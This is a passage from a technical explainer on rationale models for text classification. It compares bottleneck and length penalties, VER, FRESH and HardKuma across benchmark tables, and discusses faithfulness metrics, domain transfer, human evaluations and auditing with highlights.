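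| Probability of keeping the sentence | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 |
| 1 | 2.303 |

For a ten-sentence review, the bottleneck penalty is zero if the generator gives every sentence a 0.1 probability of being kept, and 2.303 + 9 × 0.105 = 3.25 if it always keeps the third sentence and drops the rest. Both generators keep one sentence on average, so the word-counting penalty of Lei and colleagues would be about the same for each. The bottleneck penalizes a definite choice because a choice that depends on the text carries information about it. The generator makes such a choice only if it lowers the prediction loss by enough to offset the penalty.

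The penalty depends only on the selection probabilities, so it is the same for keeping a sentence as a code for the label as for keeping an informative one. The derivation also contains a term for the content of the kept sentences, which Paranjape and colleagues treat as a constant and drop. That term is constant only if the model keeps about the intended share of text and does not tend to select unusually informative sentences.

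The base rate controls length well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the target was 20% of the sentences, and the trained generator selected 22% on average. With another penalty that applied only above the target, the selection ended at 4%, because selecting too few sentences was not penalized.

### Where the accuracy goes

When Liu and colleagues developed VER, they split the loss into remaining uncertainty and the predictor's misfit. The same split applies to a classifier given the full text, and subtracting its loss from the rationale model's gives the price of selection:

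$$\text{loss}(Z) - \text{loss}(X) = \left[H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X)\right] + D_Z - D_X.$$

$D_Z$ and $D_X$ measure how badly each predictor fits its own input. The bracket is the information lost with the unselected words. Some of those words are themselves evidence, such as a second complaint about the smell, and others provide the context that gives the selected words their meaning.

A review of *Babe: Pig in the City* shows how a rationale can lose context. The reviewer calls the original *Babe* the best family film in years but finds the sequel more painful than funny. Paranjape and colleagues' model relied on the praise for the first film and predicted a positive review. Without the rest of the text, the predictor was unlikely to detect that the praise was for a different film.

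$D_Z$ is the accuracy lost to harder training, and it can be large. On beer palate, VER and the 2016 model both kept about 15% of the words, but VER reached 83.9% accuracy and the 2016 model 75.0%. Since both kept the same amount of text, the 2016 model's lower score came from its training, not the length limit. VER did better partly because it selected better words and partly because its predictor handled them better. On hotel reviews, where the 2016 model was already above 96%, VER gained less than one point.

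### Why cutting text can help

The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a drop in performance inevitable because the discarded text usually holds useful information. This is true of a perfect predictor. If the generator uses only the text to make its selection, the selection cannot hold more information about the label than the full text does.

A selection can predict better than the full text despite holding less information, because real predictors are imperfect and a long text contains more irrelevant detail that can cause errors. As an invented example, suppose the full text leaves an uncertainty of 0.20 and its predictor adds a misfit of 0.15, for a loss of 0.35. If a selection leaves an uncertainty of 0.25 but its predictor adds a misfit of only 0.05, the loss is 0.30.

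Paranjape and colleagues tested this on five tasks from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, by training one model on nothing but the passages that people had marked as evidence. MultiRC asks whether an answer to a question about a passage is right, and Evidence Inference asks what a medical trial found about a treatment. The figures are F1 scores for the label, averaged over five runs:

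| Task | Full text | Human rationales | Bottleneck | Length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 83.3 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| Movie reviews | 91.0 | 97.0 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 63.7 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 71.7 | 46.3 | 44.7 |

Human rationales beat the full text on every task, but these figures overstate what a generator could achieve. The annotators knew the label and marked passages that support it. In a mixed film review labelled positive, they would mark the praise, so the marking reveals the label. The full-text model was also at a disadvantage on the last two tasks, whose documents run to thousands of words. It saw only one window of each document, chosen by matching words with the question, and for Evidence Inference only about half of these windows contained any marked evidence. FEVER and MultiRC have short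 documents, so their gains of 2.3 and 9.8 points are better evidence that removing noise helps.

Accuracy with the learned selections is 0.4 to 7.0 points lower than with the full text on all five tasks. Adding human rationales for a quarter of the training texts nearly closed the gap on FEVER (88.8) and MultiRC (66.4). On BoolQ, adding them lowered the score from 65.2 to 63.4, although Paranjape and colleagues count it as a third success.

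Classifiers have occasionally scored higher on a learned selection of words than on the full text. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) reports an F1 of 97.1 from selected words and 96.9 from whole texts on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. This shows that selection can work with little loss of accuracy on easy sentiment data, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak evidence that it improves the classifier.

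### FRESH: selecting first and predicting afterwards

The Yelp result comes from a method that avoids joint training altogether. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call it FRESH. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score every word, for example by its attention weights or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the unbroken stretch with the highest total, up to a fixed share of the text.
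3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the kept words alone.

The scores in the first step need not explain the first classifier faithfully, because they only determine what the second classifier receives. Training doesn't require passing a gradient through a discrete choice or tuning penalty weights. Because the two networks train separately, they cannot learn a shared code.

Jain and colleagues used BERT-type networks and the same share of text for every method. The figures are F1 scores for selections of the top-scoring words, with the lowest and highest scores from repeated runs in brackets. SST is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

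| Method | SST, 20% | AgNews, 20% | Evidence Inference, 10% | Movies, 30% | MultiRC, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | .90 | .94 | .73 | .95 | .68 |
| 2016 model | .74 (.47–.84) | .92 (.90–.92) | .47 (.38–.53) | .87 (.80–.91) | .64 (.61–.65) |
| HardKuma variant | .59 (.58–.61) | .72 (.19–.80) | .50 (.38–.60) | – | .44 (.30–.55) |
| FRESH, gradients | .68 (.67–.70) | .86 (.85–.86) | .62 (.61–.64) | .93 (.92–.94) | .66 (.65–.67) |
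| FRESH, attention | .81 (.80–.82) | .91 (.90–.91) | .66 (.64–.70) | .94 (.93–.95) | .63 (.62–.64) |

FRESH's main advantage is reliability. On SST, the best run of the 2016 model (.84) beats the best run of FRESH (.82), but the 2016 model's worst run is close to useless. The HardKuma figures are a poor guide to how well that method can perform, because Jain and colleagues did not tune it, and Guerreiro and Martins later found that it needs careful tuning.

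The loss in accuracy also depends on how many words the percentage leaves. An SST sentence averages 17 words, so keeping 20% leaves three or four, and FRESH loses nine points. A film review averages 728 words, so keeping 30% leaves more than 200, and the loss is one point.

The choice of full-text classifier matters as much. On film reviews, the full-text models scored 91.0 in Paranjape and colleagues' work, 95 in Jain and colleagues' and 97.0 in DeYoung and colleagues', so FRESH's 94 would count as a three-point gain against the first and a three-point loss against the last. One likely reason for the spread is that BERT accepts only 512 tokens at a time and the average review is longer. DeYoung and colleagues put a recurrent network on top of BERT to handle longer texts. The 2016 model trained on labels alone scored five points below their full-text model on film reviews (92.0 against 97.0)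 and nearly six below it on sentence pairs (90.3 against 96.0).

### New domains

A selector might do better than a full-text classifier on unfamiliar data if it discards details peculiar to its training set. It might also do worse, because it has learned to look for words that the new texts do not contain. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained HardKuma and FRESH on one kind of review and tested them on others without retraining. HardKuma used a recurrent network (an LSTM) and FRESH used BERT, so each has its own full-text baseline. FRESH's word scores here are attention weights multiplied by their gradients. The F1 scores are averages of five runs:

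| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM, full text | HardKuma | BERT, full text | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 81.7 | 77.6 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| SST | IMDB | 71.9 | 65.7 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| SST | Yelp | 68.7 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 87.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 | 87.9 |
| IMDB | SST | 77.5 | 73.6 | 85.8 | 80.9 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 41.0 | 47.2 | 91.0 | 87.8 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
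| Yelp | SST | 80.4 | 72.4 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 84.5 | 73.3 | 88.6 | 78.0 |

The study also covers three types of Amazon product review, where HardKuma stayed within two points of the full-text network throughout. Across all the data, HardKuma lost an average of 2.6 points on the domain it was trained on and 2.2 on new ones. FRESH's average loss grew from 2.9 points to 5.4, mostly because of the two cases where a model trained on Yelp was tested on film reviews.

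Chrysostomou and Aletras stress that HardKuma did not differ significantly from the full-text network in nine of the twelve transfers, and that FRESH did not in five. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five of HardKuma's transfers have gaps of nearly four points or more but only three differ significantly, so with five runs the test can miss differences of that size. In the transfer from IMDB to Yelp, the full-text network itself failed. HardKuma also beat FRESH in the transfer from Yelp to SST and on Amazon's digital music reviews, although Chrysostomou and Aletras write that FRESH was better in every case.

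The failures from Yelp may come from how the selector chooses words. Trained on Yelp, HardKuma kept about 11 words of a Yelp review and a similar number of a much longer IMDB review. On SST it kept 14% of the sentence, or two to three words, whereas a HardKuma model trained on SST kept 57%. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that the very large Yelp training set led the models to learn terms specific to that domain. In one example, a model trained on Yelp gave most weight to "behavior" in a film sentence whose key word was "funny". Such a choice does more harm in a rationale model than in an ordinary classifier, because the predictor never receives the word that the selector left out.

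### Later years and added text

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test over time, training on older texts and testing on newer ones. For instance, they trained on news stories from 2004 to 2006 and tested on stories from 2007 and early 2008. HardKuma's F1 on news topics fell from 85% on the original test set to 77% on the latest stories. On fact-checking articles, SPECTRA's fell from about 50% to 40%. Full-text classifiers also lose accuracy as language changes, so these drops are not all due to selection. Zhao and colleagues found that where HardKuma and SPECTRA had matched the full-text network on texts from the training period, they also performed about as well as it did on later texts. FRESH with scaled attention performed nearly as well as BERT on five of the six datasets.

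The selected words changed along with the topics, so the selector had not simply memorised a list of words. The rationales often contained "web", "site" and "published" in the older fact-checking articles, and "video", "social" and "post" in the newer ones.

In principle, a rationale model has an advantage when someone adds irrelevant text to a document, because that text cannot affect the predictor unless the generator selects it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues as evidence that training on rationales can make a predictor more robust. But the generator also processes the added text and may select it. The 2016 model usually selected the punctuation added in the IMDB experiment, although that punctuation was especially likely to be selected because it had predicted the label in training. A rationale model is therefore only as robust to added text as its generator,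 but if the generator selects added words, readers can see them in the rationale.

### What the reader can verify

Suppose a model predicts four stars for smell and selects "a nice blend of caramel" as its rationale. Anyone with access to the predictor can run it on those words alone and get the same four stars. Changing the rest of the review doesn't change the output as long as the mask stays the same. Highlights taken from an ordinary classifier don't guarantee either of these properties.

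The choice of words may already determine the decision, and that choice remains unexplained. Jain and colleagues concede that FRESH does not explain why a particular rationale was selected, and that they do not clearly understand how the second classifier uses it. FRESH's word scores come from a classifier that has processed the full text and made its own prediction, so the second classifier may receive only one side of a mixed review.

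The objection matters most when the stakes are high. Jain and colleagues want faithful explanations partly so that people can tell whether a model exploits a sensitive feature such as gender. If a rationale contains no gendered words, the predictor received none, but the generator received the full text and may have picked different evidence for men and for women.

The restriction on the predictor is still useful here, because gendered words in the unselected text can affect the output only by changing the selection. An auditor can test for this by changing "he" to "she" in the unselected text and running the whole system again. If the output changes, the selection must have changed too, and the auditor can compare the two selections. In an ordinary classifier, the same edit could change the output without any visible trace of how. The auditor still has to run the test, because a single rationale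 does not reveal the generator's influence.

### Whether rationales help people

Jain and colleagues also tested rationales on people. They took 100 texts each from the film reviews and MultiRC, showed each rationale to three Mechanical Turk workers, and asked for the label and a confidence rating from 1 to 4. The accuracy below is for the majority answer. The rationales selected by the model or at random are unbroken stretches of text.

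| Text shown | Movies, accuracy | Movies, confidence | MultiRC, accuracy | MultiRC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | .99 | 3.44 | .87 | 3.50 |
| Random stretch | .84 | 3.18 | .65 | 2.85 |
| 2016 model | .88 | 3.39 | .57 | 2.90 |
| FRESH | .92 | 3.31 | .69 | 2.78 |

The random stretches do surprisingly well. A random 30% of a film review is about 200 words, usually enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. FRESH's eight-point lead over random selection is suggestive with 100 reviews, and its four-point lead on MultiRC could easily be noise. The 2016 model's rationales for MultiRC did worse than random text, yet people were slightly more confident in their answers.

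People found unbroken stretches of text easier to read than scattered words. For the 2016 model's film rationales, the average readability rating was 4.17 out of 5 for stretches and 2.90 for separate words. FRESH predicted labels about equally well with either, so choosing stretches sacrifices little accuracy.

The workers guessed the true label, which tests whether a rationale contains enough evidence for a person, a form of plausibility. It does not test whether rationales help someone decide when to trust the model. Testing that would require showing workers the model's output, some with the rationale and some without it, and measuring how often they caught its mistakes. A rationale that makes a wrong prediction look well supported could lead them to catch fewer mistakes, even if it scored well in the label-guessing task.

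### Scoring highlights that nothing enforces

Someone who cannot accept a less accurate predictor can keep the full-text classifier and use a post hoc method to estimate which words mattered. The classifier may have used every word, so the highlighted words have to be tested separately. DeYoung and colleagues do this with their sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. They rank all the words by importance, take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the resulting changes in the classifier's probability. LIME, one of the methods they tested, deletes words at random many times and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. The last column measures agreement with human annotations, where higher is better.

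| Dataset and method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | .129 | .097 | .417 |
| Movies, LIME | .187 | .093 | .280 |
| Movies, random | .058 | .330 | .259 |
| Sentence pairs, attention | .105 | .583 | .395 |
| Sentence pairs, LIME | .437 | .389 | .513 |
| Sentence pairs, random | .081 | .487 | .357 |

On film reviews, attention agrees with people far better than LIME does, but removing the words LIME picks affects the classifier more. On sentence pairs, the words with the most attention are less sufficient than random words. A plausible highlight can therefore be a poor guide to what the classifier used.

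Sufficiency scores are easy to misread without a random baseline. Chrysostomou and Aletras use a rescaled sufficiency score on which higher is better. For a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, scaled attention scored .32 on Yelp and .45 on SST, which the classifier had not been trained on. But random words scored .23 on Yelp and .41 on SST, so scaled attention's lead over chance shrank from .09 to .04.

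Sufficiency scores can also contradict a direct test of the selected words. Zhao and colleagues compared two scoring methods. One multiplies each word's vector by its gradient, and the other, DeepLift, compares the network's activity with its activity on an empty input. DeepLift had the worse sufficiency scores. But a new classifier trained on DeepLift's selected words reproduced the full-text model's output for about 80% of later Yelp reviews, while one trained on the other method's words did so for 55%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency is not a trustworthy measure of faithfulness.

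This is probably because the two tests use different classifiers. Sufficiency gives fragments to a classifier trained on whole texts, which may handle fragments badly. The new classifier has learned to handle fragments, but it may also have learned regularities in how the method selects words. With a hard rationale model, there is no dispute over the predictor's input, because the predictor receives only the selected words.

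### Paying in computation instead

Edit-based explanations also leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged, but they take time to compute, about 15 seconds per review for MiCE. That time is needed only when someone wants an explanation, whereas a rationale model's lower accuracy affects the classification of every text. If a company classifies 5,000 reviews and has to explain 50 of them, MiCE would need about 12 minutes. A rationale model that is three percentage points less accurate than the original classifier would make 150 more errors.

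The balance changes if every output needs a justification that someone can check. Editing all 5,000 reviews would take most of a day. Pairing a full-text classifier's outputs with rationales from a separate model would preserve accuracy but would not help, because the outputs would no longer depend only on the highlighted words.

A large language model can produce highlights without another system if the user asks it to list the words behind its answer. Unlike a hard mask, the list does not stop unlisted words from deciding the answer. Liu and colleagues cite several 2023 papers that found language models weak at extracting passages, though newer models may be better at it. In more recent tests by Kalyvas and colleagues, changing only the words a model had listed reversed its answer about as often as unrestricted edits did, but this is little evidence of whether the unlisted words mattered.

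One can enforce such a list by giving the model only the listed words in a new conversation and using its second answer as the output. That answer can then depend on no other part of the text. This turns the language model into a rationale model that takes two calls. Like other rationale models, it can lose context that the classification needs, and it doesn't explain why the first call chose those words.
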